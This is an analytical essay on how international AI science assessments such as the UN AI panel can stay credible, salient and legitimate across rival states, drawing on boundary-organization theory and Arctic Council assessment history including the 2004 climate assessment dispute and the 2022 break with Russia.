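# Designing international AI science assessments that stay credible across rival states

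## What makes a science assessment believed, useful and accepted

A science assessment is a structured review of existing research that experts carry out to inform decisions. The best-known examples are the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments. *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* (Clark, Mitchell and Cash, 2006), the opening chapter of the book *Global Environmental Assessments*, counts an exercise as an assessment if its results are public and it is formal enough for an outsider to identify its products, participants and issuing authority. This definition excludes a scientist's private briefing to a minister. The chapter also refers to "selected" knowledge, a useful term because someone always chooses what an assessment includes.

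Governments that compete over AI now have shared assessments of it. The International AI Safety Report (the AI Safety Report) began after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, chairs it. In February 2026, the UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), which Bengio co-chairs with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The Arctic Council, an older forum where the United States, Russia and six other Arctic states sit with six Indigenous organizations, has produced shared environmental science since the 1990s, though its cooperation with Russia broke down in 2022.

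Each of these bodies has to satisfy rival states, which compete for power or security and suspect each other's motives. Many scholars of international relations doubt that this can work. They argue that officials assume other governments release information to gain an advantage, so a shared report is one more way for strong states to steer weak ones. Clark and colleagues take this doubt seriously but point out that governments sometimes badly want outside knowledge. A state whose welfare depends on what other states do has reason to listen, and after a shock such as the discovery of the ozone hole, officials have sought out experts with foreign contacts.

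### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) argue in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* that audiences judge scientific advice on its salience and legitimacy as well as its credibility. Scientists who advise governments long assumed that getting the science right was enough. The paper explains the three criteria with a simple example that starts with one scientist and one official in separate institutions. The scientist may study something interesting that has no bearing on the official's choices, which is a problem of salience. If a second scientist gives conflicting advice, the official has to decide whom to believe, and credibility becomes a problem. If a second official with different interests is added, people start to ask whose concerns shaped the inquiry, which is a question of legitimacy. In this example, legitimacy becomes an acute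 problem only when there is more than one decision maker, as there always is in an international assessment.

An assessment is credible to an audience if they find its evidence and reasoning scientifically sound. Few officials can check this themselves, so they judge instead by who took part, which organizations backed the work, whether interests seemed to decide the result, and whether the same people were right last time.

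An assessment is salient if it answers questions its users face, in time for their decisions. A farmer who needs to know when the rains will start gets little help from a forecast of the season's total. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s lacked salience. Its main audience, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, had little interest in the questions the assessors had asked and largely ignored it.

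An assessment has legitimacy if those affected see the process as fair, unbiased and respectful of their views. The IPCC had problems with legitimacy early on, when participants from developing countries objected to how few of their scientists and perspectives it included.

These three qualities are judgments that particular people make, so a report can be credible in Ottawa and not in Moscow. People are also readier to find a report sound or fair when others already do. Among rivals the effect might reverse, and praise from Beijing could count against a report in the US Congress. Cash and colleagues add that an assessment must reach a threshold on all three qualities with several audiences at once, and that a serious shortfall in one quality can undo the others. Clark and colleagues treat passing these thresholds as necessary for influence but not sufficient.

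### The cases behind the framework

Cash's group based the 2002 paper on a literature review, workshops with practitioners, and original case research in four areas: groundwater on the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasts in the Pacific and southern Africa, international crop breeding, and North Atlantic fisheries. The groundwater case offers the clearest comparison. In southwest Nebraska, a local water district and a county extension agent (a university employee who advises farmers) brokered the development of a computer model of the aquifer. Farmers and state managers supplied the questions, such as how a cap on pumping would affect the water level, while federal scientists did the modelling and kept their own peer review. Several Texas districts had no such brokers, and by the late 1990s they wanted to regulate pumping but lacked the models that might have persuaded their voters.

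The group summarized its argument in the 2003 journal paper *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, which drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*. The 2006 book added nine empirical chapters on subjects from biosafety negotiations to Zimbabwean farmers' use of rainfall forecasts.

This is decent evidence that credibility alone does not make an assessment influential. It is much weaker evidence of how much of each quality an assessment needs, or whether the qualities cause influence at all. The researchers inferred the three qualities from a first round of cases and then went back to their cases to look for them, so the later findings are not an independent check. Clark and colleagues say they explore propositions and leave the testing of hypotheses to others, and Cash and colleagues admit they found no successful formula for balancing the three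 qualities. Some chapters also suggest other causes of influence. Stacy VanDeveer, who studied acid rain assessments in Central and Eastern Europe, attributed their growing influence largely to a changing political context and gave little credit to changes in the assessments. By contrast, Liliana Andonova found that Polish and Bulgarian actors responded differently to assessments for the European Union and the World Bank, and traced the difference to how the assessors had worked.

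Another doubt about the framework is that it has fewer cases to offer rival states. In *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000), William Clark distinguishes two problems that look alike. A farmer who gets a forecast wonders whether the forecaster is competent and means well. When two adversaries need a common set of facts, each would happily settle the matter on technical knowledge, provided the knowledge is its own. Most of the cases with farmers, fishers and water managers are closer to the farmer's problem, while the United States and China have the adversaries' problem.

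### When one quality costs another

The three qualities interfere with each other. If assessors involve officials in setting the questions, the answers become more useful, but the science starts to look political. Excluding officials to protect the science makes assessors lose touch with what officials need, and the officials may call the process unfair. Including more participants for fairness can change the report's subject so much that it no longer helps the readers who first wanted it.

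The Health Effects Institute, an American body that funds and reviews research on air pollution from vehicles, protected its credibility in ways that made its work less useful. Its founders gave it elaborate protections, including an independent board and separate committees to commission research and to criticize it. When the US National Academy of Sciences reviewed the institute in 1993, it found that the research was of high quality but not relevant or timely enough.

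The UN Panel faces a similar trade-off between speed and review. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI before moving to a think tank, says the IPCC takes six to seven years over an assessment cycle and its biodiversity counterpart about three, which leaves time for extensive review of drafts (Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*). The UN Panel must report every year and can also issue short thematic briefs between reports, with lighter scientific scrutiny. A six-year cycle would be too slow to be useful for AI, so the Panel has little choice, but working faster leaves less time for review.

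The same step can sometimes make an assessment more believable, useful and accepted. A Pacific forecasting centre that Cash's group studied built local rainfall and streamflow data into its El Niño forecasts. Island water managers found the forecasts more useful and easier to believe because they covered places the managers knew, and the managers had helped produce them. Bringing experts from an excluded country into an assessment can have the same effect if they know things the other experts do not. Assessors can also handle conflicting demands at different stages. In the US National Assessment of Climate Change, the organizers first asked regional groups what to study, then left the analysis to a narrower group of experts.

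### From boundary work to boundary organizations

All these trade-offs concern where science stops and politics starts, and sociologists of science have argued for decades that no fixed line exists. Thomas Gieryn called the drawing of such lines "boundary work". Scientists do it when they expel frauds and pseudo-scientists, and advisers do it when they tell a regulator that a question is technical and so for advisers to answer. Clark and colleagues quote Gieryn's description of the separation as an "interests-driven pragmatic accomplishment". Sheila Jasanoff, who studied scientific advice to American regulators, found that blurring the line could produce better policy than insisting on it.

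If the line between science and politics is easily moved, politicians can interfere in research, and scientists can take over decisions that belong to voters. Guston (2001), in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, lists things that may keep the line stable. One is the boundary object, which people on both sides can use for their own purposes. For example, scientists use a patent to establish priority, and politicians use it to measure what research money bought. A "standardized package", such as a model contract for joint research, goes further and changes how both sides work. Both depend on consent that either side can withdraw, so Guston added the boundary organization, an institution that works between science and politics and answers to both.

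The workshop report gives three criteria for a boundary organization. It must give people the opportunity, and sometimes the incentive, to make and use boundary objects and standardized packages. It must involve people from both science and politics, along with professionals who mediate between them. And it must work between the two, with a distinct line of accountability to each.

Guston based the last criterion on principal-agent theory, which economists and political scientists use to study delegation. A principal gives an agent a task but cannot fully see what the agent knows or does, so the principal offers incentives and monitors the agent. A boundary organization is an agent with two principals: politicians, who want evidence that research serves public goals, and scientists, who want support for their research and protection for its integrity. The organization survives by satisfying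 both, and Guston thought this would keep it stable because each side would resist a pull towards the other.

### When the political principal is several hostile states

Guston's scheme allows for a divided political side. The US Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment answered to both Democrats and Republicans, through a governing board and the committees that used its studies. It negotiated the parties' differences internally, study by study, and produced reports that either party could use. The Health Effects Institute faced an even sharper division, since the Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry distrusted each other's research. Each paid about $3 million and had to approve appointments to the board, which then ran the institute without them. The institute was still operating nearly two decades later. Rivalry between sponsors can thus push an agent towards neutrality,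 because work that favours one sponsor will lose the other's support.

This arrangement is harder to maintain between hostile states than between American parties or car makers. Congress gave the car makers a reason to cooperate with a 1977 law that required them to show that their products did not threaten public health, but no legislature has authority over both Washington and Beijing. A state can also leave the assessment or ignore its result, whereas a party cannot easily leave Congress. Even in Congress, neutrality gave the Office of Technology Assessment little protection. A new Republican majority abolished it in 1995, mainly to show fiscal discipline.

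Monitoring also works differently when the sponsors are rivals. A single sponsor can read drafts for bias to keep the agent honest, but when one of two rivals does this, the other sees a way to influence the assessment. The scientific principal is no longer a neutral counterweight either, because scientists have nationalities and employers. Guston and colleagues report that studies of UN ozone diplomacy found that negotiators presumed scientific information reflected the political interests of the country that produced it. Negotiators also had to convince their own citizens that accepting the shared science was not a sell-out.

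Clark Miller, a contributor to the same workshop, thought that international bodies needed a different model. Miller studied the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice, which the 1992 UN climate convention created. Its members are government representatives with relevant expertise, and their formal role is to supply advice. Miller found that they mostly behaved like a legislative subcommittee, asking others for advice, arguing over it, and passing a collective judgment up to the governments. They handled material that Miller called hybrid, a mixture of facts and values that nobody could cleanly separate. Even to count a country's greenhouse gas emissions, governments first have to agree on what is worth counting.

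Miller calls this work "hybrid management." Delegates combine technical and value judgments into a usable standard. They take scientific claims apart to expose hidden assumptions. The consensus rule encourages this because any country can hold up an issue. They decide which institution will handle each question, sometimes by declaring it "scientific" or "political." They also try to make the result believable to many national audiences. For emissions, they had several ways to do this. Countries could choose methods that their own public would trust, but had to compare them openly with the IPCC's default methods. Delegates could bargain with experts behind closed doors, and formal consensus then gave the outcome the backing of all the governments.

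This picture is more realistic for rival states because it does not assume two clearly divided camps. It also suggests a modest solution, in which the parties keep different methods as long as each shows how its own compares with a common one. The drawback is that a body that decides by consensus, while giving small sceptical parties a hearing, also lets large ones veto its work. The delegates in Miller's case were officials, whereas the UN Panel's members are individual experts, so the comparison fits the governments around the Panel better than the Panel itself.

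### One sentence in three capitals

The table gives plausible government reactions to an invented sentence from an assessment: "AI agents can now find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software with little human help." The reactions are inferred from the definitions above; nobody has surveyed these governments about the sentence.

| | Washington | Beijing | A small state with no large AI developer |
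|---|---|---|---|
| **Credibility** | High if the authors tested leading American models; officials can compare the claim with domestic results | Doubtful if the evidence is mostly American companies' tests that Chinese laboratories cannot repeat | Officials cannot check, so they look at who signed, and whether experts from both powers did |
| **Salience** | Limited: officials want to know which other states have the capability, and how soon | Limited: officials want to know whether their own systems are exposed | Low: officials need to know what to repair first, with few staff |
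| **Legitimacy** | Falls if governments could edit the sentence | Falls if Chinese experts joined late, or if the sentence seems to prepare a case for trade restrictions | Falls if nobody from a comparable country helped choose the question |

Most improvements to the sentence would have drawbacks. Naming the countries whose models have the capability would help Washington, but Beijing could take it as an accusation. Publishing the full test procedure would let Chinese laboratories repeat the work, but it might also help attackers, and American officials could object for that reason. A line on which kinds of software to repair first would help the small state with almost no drawback for the others, but it is the line that authors from two large powers are most likely to forget.

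Doubts about who the experts work for affect whether an assessment is believed, useful and accepted. Oweke notes that four of the UN Panel's forty members work mainly for large American technology companies, in a field where industry pays for much of the research. These members' knowledge of frontier systems may make the assessment more accurate, but it may be less acceptable because of who employs them.

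### Criticisms of the framework

One complaint is that nobody can measure the three qualities. *From regional climate models to usable information* restates the test as whether information is salient, credible and legitimate enough, but "enough" has no fixed level. Cash and colleagues say that thresholds vary by issue and over time, and they claim only that thresholds exist, which is hard to refute. Still, researchers can ask people about their judgments. For the aquifer research, David Cash interviewed more than 80 scientists, managers, extension agents and farmers and surveyed 220 county agents. Asking Chinese and American officials what they think of a draft would be harder, and their answers might be strategic, but the difficulty lies more in reaching them than in defining what to measure.

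Critics can also object that analysts apply the labels after they know the outcome. *Institutional partnerships enable long-term use of Earth observations* may be an example. It is a retrospective account of a programme of regional hubs for satellite data, and it attributes the programme's legitimacy to the hubs' location in respected institutions, its credibility to the work with leading scientists, and its salience to the participatory design. The account may be right. But the International Research Institute for Climate Prediction, an American centre, also had leading scientists and set out to serve users, and it struggled in southern Africa as a foreign institution. If it had succeeded, an analyst could have given the same three explanations. Comparisons such as Nebraska with Texas help a little. It would be better to record, before a report is published, which audience is likely to reject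 it and on which ground, and then check the prediction against the response.

The most serious objection is that talk of a "boundary" can hide who holds power. *'It's like these scientists own the rains'*, a study of disaster warnings in Malawi, draws on Jasanoff to argue that institutional authority and funding help decide what counts as credible, so outside models often prevail over local knowledge. *Nondemarcated Spaces of Knowledge-Informed Policy Making* questions whether the boundary metaphor suits international relations, given how scientists and other actors in global policy interact.

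Work on the Arctic shows that the boundary object metaphor can help explain how cooperation continues but can miss who loses influence. *The Arctic as a boundary object* (Hansen-Magnusson and Gehrke, 2025) treats the region itself as the object that governments, Indigenous peoples and others negotiate over. Because they negotiate in many forums, some cooperation can continue when the Arctic Council stalls. But Hansen-Magnusson and Gehrke add that some boundary work is competitive, and that spreading it across forums is likely to weaken some groups. Indigenous organizations have a standing in the Council that lets them effectively veto state projects, and they may lose that power if the work moves elsewhere, even if cooperation survives.

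Defenders can answer that the framework includes legitimacy to catch this problem. Before the northern cod off Newfoundland collapsed, official stock assessments used catch data from the offshore fleet and had no way to include the inshore fishermen, whose catches were falling. The fishermen called the process unfair, and the missing data also made the science worse. Canada's fisheries department later opened its assessments to more of the people affected, and preliminary interviews suggested that both legitimacy and credibility had improved. This defence holds for people who can complain and be heard. But if nobody thinks to ask a government that had no part in choosing an assessment's questions, its dissatisfaction may never be noticed.

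## How Arctic Council working groups produce assessments

From the early 1990s until 2022, Russian and American scientists assessed the Arctic environment together, and their governments agreed on how to summarise the results. They did this through a forum with little money and no power to compel action. Ulmer and Clement, in *The Arctic Council as a Model for Regional Collaboration*, trace it to a 1987 speech in which the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev said he was open to a multilateral body for the region. In 1991 the eight Arctic states (Canada, Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway, Sweden, the United States and the Soviet Union) adopted the Arctic Environmental Protection Strategy, with programmes on pollution monitoring, wildlife, the marine environment and emergencies. In 1996, with Russia replacing the Soviet Union, they signed the Ottawa Declaration, which founded the Arctic Council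 and put the four programmes under it. The programmes became working groups, the expert bodies that carry out the Council's projects. Two more working groups followed, on sustainable development and on reducing pollution.

### A weak forum with a narrow remit

Until 2022, ministers met every two years. Between those meetings, diplomats known as Senior Arctic Officials met two or three times a year to oversee the working groups. Balton and Haig (2026), in *Revitalizing the Arctic Council*, point out that the Council must take every decision by consensus of the eight states, so it cannot formally expel a member without that member's consent. Any state can also block a text it dislikes.

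The Arctic Council began without a bureaucracy or a stable budget, according to Chater's *An Explanation for the Growing Institutional Capacity of the Arctic Council*. It announced a permanent secretariat only in 2011 and a project fund in 2014. Governments choose which work to fund, and many of the scientists who contribute to assessments are volunteers.

Six Indigenous organizations, among them the Saami Council and the Russian Association of Indigenous Peoples of the North, sit with the states as Permanent Participants. The Arctic Council's founding declaration promises them "active participation and full consultation", but it also says there should always be fewer of them than member states. They have no vote, so the near-veto that Hansen-Magnusson and Gehrke describe exists only in practice and depends on governments being unwilling to override them. It also depends on money. According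 to the Arctic Council's *Report of Senior Arctic Officials to Ministers* (2004), the Indigenous organizations' participation was funded by voluntary contributions from the member states and the organizations themselves, so a group might have to ask for its travel costs from a government it meant to criticize.

A footnote to the Ottawa Declaration says that the Council "should not deal with matters related to military security". Ulmer and Clement credit this exclusion with keeping the work going through the Russian invasions of Georgia in 2008 and Crimea in 2014. This is plausible, since officials could keep discussing mercury without discussing Crimea. But the footnote only limits the agenda, so it could not stop the seven states other than Russia from pausing their participation in 2022 over the war in Ukraine. Military and non-military subjects also sometimes overlap. AMAP, the working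 group on pollution and climate, has an expert group on radioactivity, which is hard to separate from nuclear submarines and weapons tests. The UN Panel on AI has a similar non-military limit.

### How AMAP makes an assessment

When AMAP updates its work on mercury, the measurements come from national programmes, because each country writes its own monitoring plan and carries it out on its own territory. AMAP tries to make the methods consistent, and its data centres apply the same statistics and quality checks to every country's data, as AMAP's *Data Compilation* explains. No state has to let a rival measure its rivers, but if a state stops sending data, nobody else can easily fill the gap.

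AMAP's heads of delegation, one for each of the eight states and six Indigenous organizations, decide whether to start an assessment. They may act on a request from ministers or a suggestion from their own experts. Under AMAP's assessment guidelines (AMAP, 2025), they also formulate the "policy-relevant science questions" that the report must address, in consultation with the lead experts. The experts then draw up a plan with an outline and a timetable, which the heads of delegation endorse. AMAP used to update its main assessments about every five years, but it now first considers whether there is enough new information to justify the work.

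Anyone can nominate an expert, but in practice the core authors are "key national experts", whom the delegations normally nominate and whose governments undertake to support them. The country with the most interest in a topic usually supplies one of the group's leaders. All of them serve in a personal capacity, and AMAP (2015) tells them to give their own views and not to promote those of a country or institution. This rule covers only the experts' conduct and relies heavily on their integrity. A government that wants a cautious chapter on mercury can still nominate a cautious author instead of instructing one.

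The authors decide what the evidence shows. AMAP suggests that they grade monitoring data by how well the laboratory documented its quality checks:

- **A:** documented quality assurance at every stage.
- **B:** documentation for part of the process.
- **C:** no documentation, but results consistent with other reports on the same kind of sample.
- **D:** no evidence of quality assurance or of compatibility with certified data.

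Authors can use data graded A or B to establish trends over time and between places. Data graded C can show only relative trends, and data graded D should be left out of the assessment. A scheme like this is useful among rival states because an author can reject a Russian or American figure for missing documentation without commenting on either country. AMAP also recommends the IPCC's terms for uncertainty, in which "high confidence" means about an eight in ten chance of being right.

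Draft chapters go through three checks. First, governments and Indigenous organizations look for missing national data. They then comment on the chapters themselves, in a review that AMAP's guidelines describe as quality assurance and "not a national 'censoring'" of the product. Finally, independent scientists review the text, ideally two or three for each major chapter. They are unpaid and, by default, anonymous, and the authors must record how they dealt with each comment. This order gives some protection against governments making a chapter vague, because the outside reviewers see the text after governments have commented and can object. According to AMAP's 2015 procedures, the national and scientific reviews sometimes run in parallel, which removes this protection.

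Heads of delegation may comment on the finished technical report but do not approve it. They do approve the summary for policymakers, a short version for governments. A science writer drafts it with the lead authors, and the heads of delegation then negotiate the text and agree on it by consensus, much as governments approve the IPCC's summaries. The lead authors must confirm that the result matches the technical report and omits nothing important. Governments therefore have the last word on the questions and the summary, and scientists have it on the findings. Indigenous delegations have more power at this level than their lack of a vote suggests, because AMAP's guidelines count them among the heads of delegation who must agree.

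The summary and its recommendations then went to the senior officials, who passed them to ministers. The ministers could endorse them, only note them, or order more work. AMAP often timed its reports for the ministers' meeting, held every two years, though it has lately timed some for IPCC reports or treaty negotiations instead.

### The 2004 climate assessment

The Arctic Climate Impact Assessment (ACIA), the best-known product of this system, severely strained the division between findings and recommendations. Ministers commissioned it in October 2000, at Barrow in Alaska, from AMAP, the wildlife working group and the International Arctic Science Committee. They asked for a review of changes in climate and ultraviolet radiation, and for policy recommendations. The United States paid for a substantial part of the secretariat, though it soon rejected the Kyoto Protocol, which limited emissions.

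More than 300 researchers, Indigenous representatives and other experts from 15 countries prepared the Arctic Climate Impact Assessment, and more than 160 independent experts reviewed it, according to the Arctic Council's *Arctic Climate Impact Assessment Policy Document* (2004). National governments also commented, but the authors took responsibility for the final text. In Senate testimony published by USINFO (2004), Robert Corell, the American scientist who chaired the assessment, described a science report of more than 1,200 pages and a 140-page plain-language overview. The policy document was to be the third part.

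ACIA drew on the knowledge of Arctic residents as well as on instruments. *Climate Change*, an account by the Inuit Circumpolar Conference, one of the Permanent Participants, gives examples from Sachs Harbour, in Canada's Northwest Territories, where people had reported slumping beaches, salmon where there had been none, and kerosene that no longer thickened in midwinter. Such observations are detailed and cover places with few weather stations, but they are hard to fit into a scheme that grades data by laboratory records. AMAP accepts in its guidelines that judging qualitative information is partly subjective, and says it is still introducing joint work with Indigenous knowledge holders step by step.

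The overview used strong language about the effects on Inuit, saying that warming was "likely to disrupt or even destroy their hunting and food sharing culture". The six Indigenous organizations also wanted their own statement at the front of the scientific volumes, for which AMAP's 2002 assessment of contaminants had set a precedent. Their statement called on the Arctic states to cut emissions significantly. According to the Inuit account, it was rejected as "too political". Indigenous people could thus help establish what was happening to them, but they had to make their demands for government action elsewhere.

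#### The dispute over recommendations

A committee with members from all eight states and all six Indigenous organizations worked on the remaining document, which covered policy. It met three times in 2003 and produced what became known as the London draft, with recommendations on cutting emissions, adapting to change, research and education. At the third meeting the American delegate presented an unsigned one-page statement. It argued that governments should see the finished science before anyone drafted recommendations from it, and that drafting them while the science was unfinished was "putting the cart alongside the horse".

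The Inuit organization suspected the United States of another motive, keeping the recommendations out of its presidential campaign. The assessment was due in October 2004, in the middle of the campaign, and the ministers' meeting later moved to the end of November, after the vote. That suspicion is one party's reading, and the American argument had some merit. AMAP's present guidelines have the science writer start on the policy summary only after peer review, which is close to the sequence the United States asked for. But ministers had approved a plan in 2000 that included recommendations, and the United States objected when the work was well advanced.

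The senior officials took over the drafting in October 2003. In January their chair wrote that they still had to decide "whether they are called recommendations or something else". They discussed a new draft in The Hague in August 2004. It contained no recommendations, only declarations like those ministers make after a meeting.

The dispute then shifted to how consensus works. The United States argued that a separate policy report needed the agreement of all the senior officials, and it withheld its agreement. The Inuit Circumpolar Conference answered that ministers had already ordered the report and that officials could not overturn the ministers' decision. Under a consensus rule, whoever defines what happens when there is no agreement has most of the power. An assessment that settles this in advance gives a dissatisfied state less to dispute later.

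The Inuit organization then took the matter outside the Council. Its chair, Sheila Watt-Cloutier, told a US Senate committee in September that the State Department was undermining an assessment that American taxpayers had largely funded. The department said in a statement that it was not trying to keep the report secret. Three senators, including John McCain, wrote to Secretary of State Colin Powell and urged the United States to follow the rules that ministers had set.

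Ministers met in Reykjavik on 24 November 2004 and issued a separate policy document after all, endorsing recommendations on mitigation, adaptation, research and outreach. The Inuit side thus won much of the argument about form but got less on substance. The ministers asked states to adopt strategies to limit emissions, "taking into account specific national circumstances", but set no target or date. The document also omits an Inuit proposal to amend the UN climate convention to recognize the effects of climate change on the Arctic. Space Daily reported that officials in Reykjavik blamed American opposition for the lack of consensus on action, and WWF-Canada's *Arctic governments miss chance to show leadership on climate change* criticized the ministers for not supporting stronger mandatory cuts.

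The scientific findings changed much less. The authors had released their overview two weeks before the ministers met, so later bargaining could not alter it. Ministers only "noted" the findings, which let them accept the assessment without vouching for each sentence. One small difference in wording is that the Inuit account lists among the key findings that vegetation zones are "very likely to shift", while the ministers' document has "projected to shift". It is unclear whether an official softened the phrase or copied it from an earlier draft, but someone who read only the policy document would miss how confident the scientists were.

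ACIA featured prominently at the UN climate conference in Buenos Aires two weeks later. Ministers told the working groups to review its chapters and report back in 2006, and several updates followed. Annika Nilsson's dissertation *A Changing Arctic Climate* found that working at the regional level had brought new people into climate research and policy and put more emphasis on the complex social and cultural effects on Indigenous peoples. These are effects on attention and research, and it would be far harder to establish any effect on the eight states' emissions.

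### The 2009 shipping assessment

The Arctic Marine Shipping Assessment led more directly to policy. As the sea ice retreats, more ships enter waters where rescue is slow and an oil spill is hard to clean up. The marine environment working group spent several years gathering information, interviewing experts and writing consensus papers on the risks. According to Ulmer and Clement, the group focused on how countries could coordinate their responses to an accident.

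In 2011 the eight states signed a binding agreement on search and rescue, and in 2013 another on marine oil pollution. Ulmer and Clement say that the assessment "played a role" in both, and Balton and Haig credit it with starting a series of improvements in how states manage Arctic shipping. It also informed the International Maritime Organization's work on the Polar Code, a set of mandatory rules for ships in polar waters. The evidence probably supports no stronger claim than "played a role". All four writers think well of the Council, and none shows that the agreements would have failed without the assessment. Governments might well have wanted a rescue treaty anyway once cruise ships began to arrive.

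The two assessments came from the same institution, so the procedure alone cannot explain why one led to treaties and the other to softly worded advice. The difference more likely comes from what governments would have had to do in each case. A stranded tanker threatens every coastal state, and Russia and Norway both gain if their coastguards know whom to call. Cutting emissions would have imposed large costs at home for benefits spread over the whole world, and the ministers noted in their own document that emissions within the Arctic were limited. For designers of other assessments, this means a good process can help rivals find a common interest but is much less likely to create one.

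### Spence on the limits of a boundary organization

In *Is a Melting Arctic Making the Arctic Council Too Cool?*, Spence (2017) analyses the Council as a boundary organization, with Indigenous organizations as a third party alongside scientists and policymakers. Spence attributes the Council's notable success to high-quality products such as the *Arctic Climate Impact Assessment* (ACIA) and the *Arctic Human Development Report*, and argues that both are boundary objects.

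The *Arctic Human Development Report*, which the Council published in 2004 under Iceland's leadership, was the first systematic comparison of living conditions around the Arctic. Countries or individual authors took responsibility for chapters and financed much of the drafting. The senior officials told ministers that the report did not reflect the views of the Council or the policies of its members, and in the same passage recommended that the Council make full use of it. A government could therefore welcome the report as a source of information without having to defend anything in it.

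Spence's main concern is that, as the Arctic changed, the Council came under pressure to become "action oriented", which Spence concludes was compromising its effectiveness as a boundary organization. In a dissertation from the same year, *Shaping or Making Policy in a Melting Arctic*, Spence argues that the Council's model suited policy shaping, meaning the production of knowledge and advice, but had not developed to support policymaking. Even so, the Council's record was inconsistent, partly for reasons outside the Council.

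The ACIA dispute fits this analysis. States cooperated on establishing what was happening, but that cooperation came under strain when the task became telling governments what to do. The shipping case fits less well because the states went on to make binding rules. But they made those rules as treaties among themselves, so the working group kept its advisory role.

### Did low visibility protect the science?

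The scientists may also have had this freedom because few politicians were paying attention. The Arctic Institute's *Form and Function* recalls that expectations of the Council were modest at first, and a forum without a budget offered little to fight over. The American intervention of 2003 also seems to support this idea, at least if the Inuit organization was right about the election, because the government objected when a report might become news.

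Yet ACIA drew more public attention than any other Council project, according to the senior officials, and it still published its findings. Publicity even helped, because the Senate hearing made it harder for the State Department to bury the policy report. The Council kept growing more prominent. Around its twentieth anniversary, E&E News' *As region thaws, leaders face changing mandate* described companies and non-Arctic governments flocking to it, and in 2018 a group of academics nominated it for the Nobel Peace Prize. Joint work continued throughout. If obscurity had been the main protection, the science should have run into more trouble as the Council became better known, and there is little sign that it did. This is not conclusive, because such accounts would not show whether an author had toned down a paragraph to avoid a quarrel.

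A better explanation is that the authors controlled the technical report and nothing in it bound anyone. Governments could accept unwelcome findings because they remained free to ignore them. One objection is that the Council protected its science by making it matter less. Ronson considers the Council effective for discussing environmental issues but finds that resistance from the largest Arctic states kept it from becoming a binding institution. Balton and Haig argue that obscurity is also a drawback, because without ministers' meetings the Council's work attracts less support and it is less likely to attempt anything ambitious.

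The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried to count the actions the Arctic Council had asked governments to take. According to the Jackson School of International Studies, the office found one actionable recommendation among the 33 paragraphs of the ministers' 1998 declaration and one among the 31 paragraphs of their 2011 declaration. That count is too strict because it leaves out everything the working groups recommended, along with a paragraph in the 1998 declaration that urged states to ratify what became the Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants. The treaty's preamble specifically mentions the Arctic and its Indigenous peoples, so Arctic concerns reached the final text. The United States signed the treaty in 2001 but has never ratified it.

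## What the 2022 break with Russia did to Arctic science

The Arctic Council survived two serious disputes before the 2022 break stopped its work. Hansen-Magnusson and Gehrke recall that after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Russia and the United States clashed at the United Nations but kept working together in the Council. Scholars spoke of "Arctic exceptionalism", meaning that the fear and greed that drive states elsewhere seemed to have little influence in the region.

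The United States started the other quarrel, at the 2019 ministers' meeting in Rovaniemi, Finland. According to ICWA, an American institute that sends writers abroad, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo held his own news conference there to warn about China. He then refused to sign a joint declaration that named climate change as a priority. Finland, which chaired the Council, published the intended declaration as a chair's statement, and the Council's work went on.

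### Why 2022 was different

Finland could deal with Pompeo's objection to a text by changing whose name was on it. Redrafting could not resolve the 2022 dispute, because seven governments objected to meeting with the eighth, Russia.

The chair of the Arctic Council passes to a different member state every two years. Canada held it when Russia took Crimea, but Russia held it in February 2022, when it began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. To carry on as before, the other seven members would have had to attend meetings led by Russian officials. This timing made the break worse, but the scale of the invasion probably mattered more. *Russian dilemma for global arctic science* (Rees and Büntgen, 2024) reports that Western institutions also ended their bilateral science programmes with Russia almost at once, and those programmes had no Russian chair to avoid.

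The Council was also easy to stay away from. It rests on a declaration rather than a treaty, so absence broke no legal duty. The same governments kept meeting Russian officials at the International Maritime Organization and under the treaty on fishing in the central Arctic Ocean, where staying away could have lost them a say over shipping or fishing. The eight Arctic states had signed a binding agreement on scientific cooperation in 2017, but it did not keep the science going.

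### From the pause to online meetings

On 3 March 2022 the seven Arctic Council states other than Russia announced that they were pausing their participation. They left open the possibility of returning, pausing only "pending consideration of the necessary modalities" for continuing the work, according to the statement quoted by Balton and Haig. Russia remained a member and continued its programme as chair, with some participation from other countries, according to High North News' *The Kingdom of Denmark's Upcoming Arctic Council Chairship*.

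In June 2022 the seven other Arctic Council states restarted the projects that had no direct Russian participation, roughly 60% of the total. That figure comes from an opinion article by Derek Chollet, an American official whose government was among those behind the pause, so it is a government's account of how much its own side had saved. The figure also counts projects without measuring how much of each one remains. A project on Arctic wildlife can count as restarted even if it no longer covers the Russian half of the Arctic.

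Norway took over the chair in May 2023 after discreet talks with Russia. Officials held both that handover meeting and the next one, in 2025, online, and the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Arctic Council* confirms that ministers have not met since the invasion. In September 2023 Norway issued guidelines that let the working groups deal with Russia in writing. A Russian expert could then comment on a draft but could not discuss it with the other authors. Even this modest step took "a few rounds" of negotiation, Norway's chair Morten Høglund said in The Watch's *Arctic Council will resume activities at the working group level*.

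On 28 February 2024 the Council announced that all eight states had agreed to gradually resume working group meetings, though only online. Experts from every member state could meet officially for the first time in two years. In May 2025 Norway handed the chair to the Kingdom of Denmark, which gave Greenland the leading role. The Council also approved work plans for 2025–2027 with 41 projects and announced its first new projects since the invasion.

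At that handover, the Trump administration again opposed any direct reference to "climate change" in the closing document, as it had in 2019. This time, the eight Arctic states agreed on a joint statement. In High North News' *Arctic Council Chairship Handover*, Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said that the statement acknowledged the importance of climate and environment and that every Arctic state had contributed to it.

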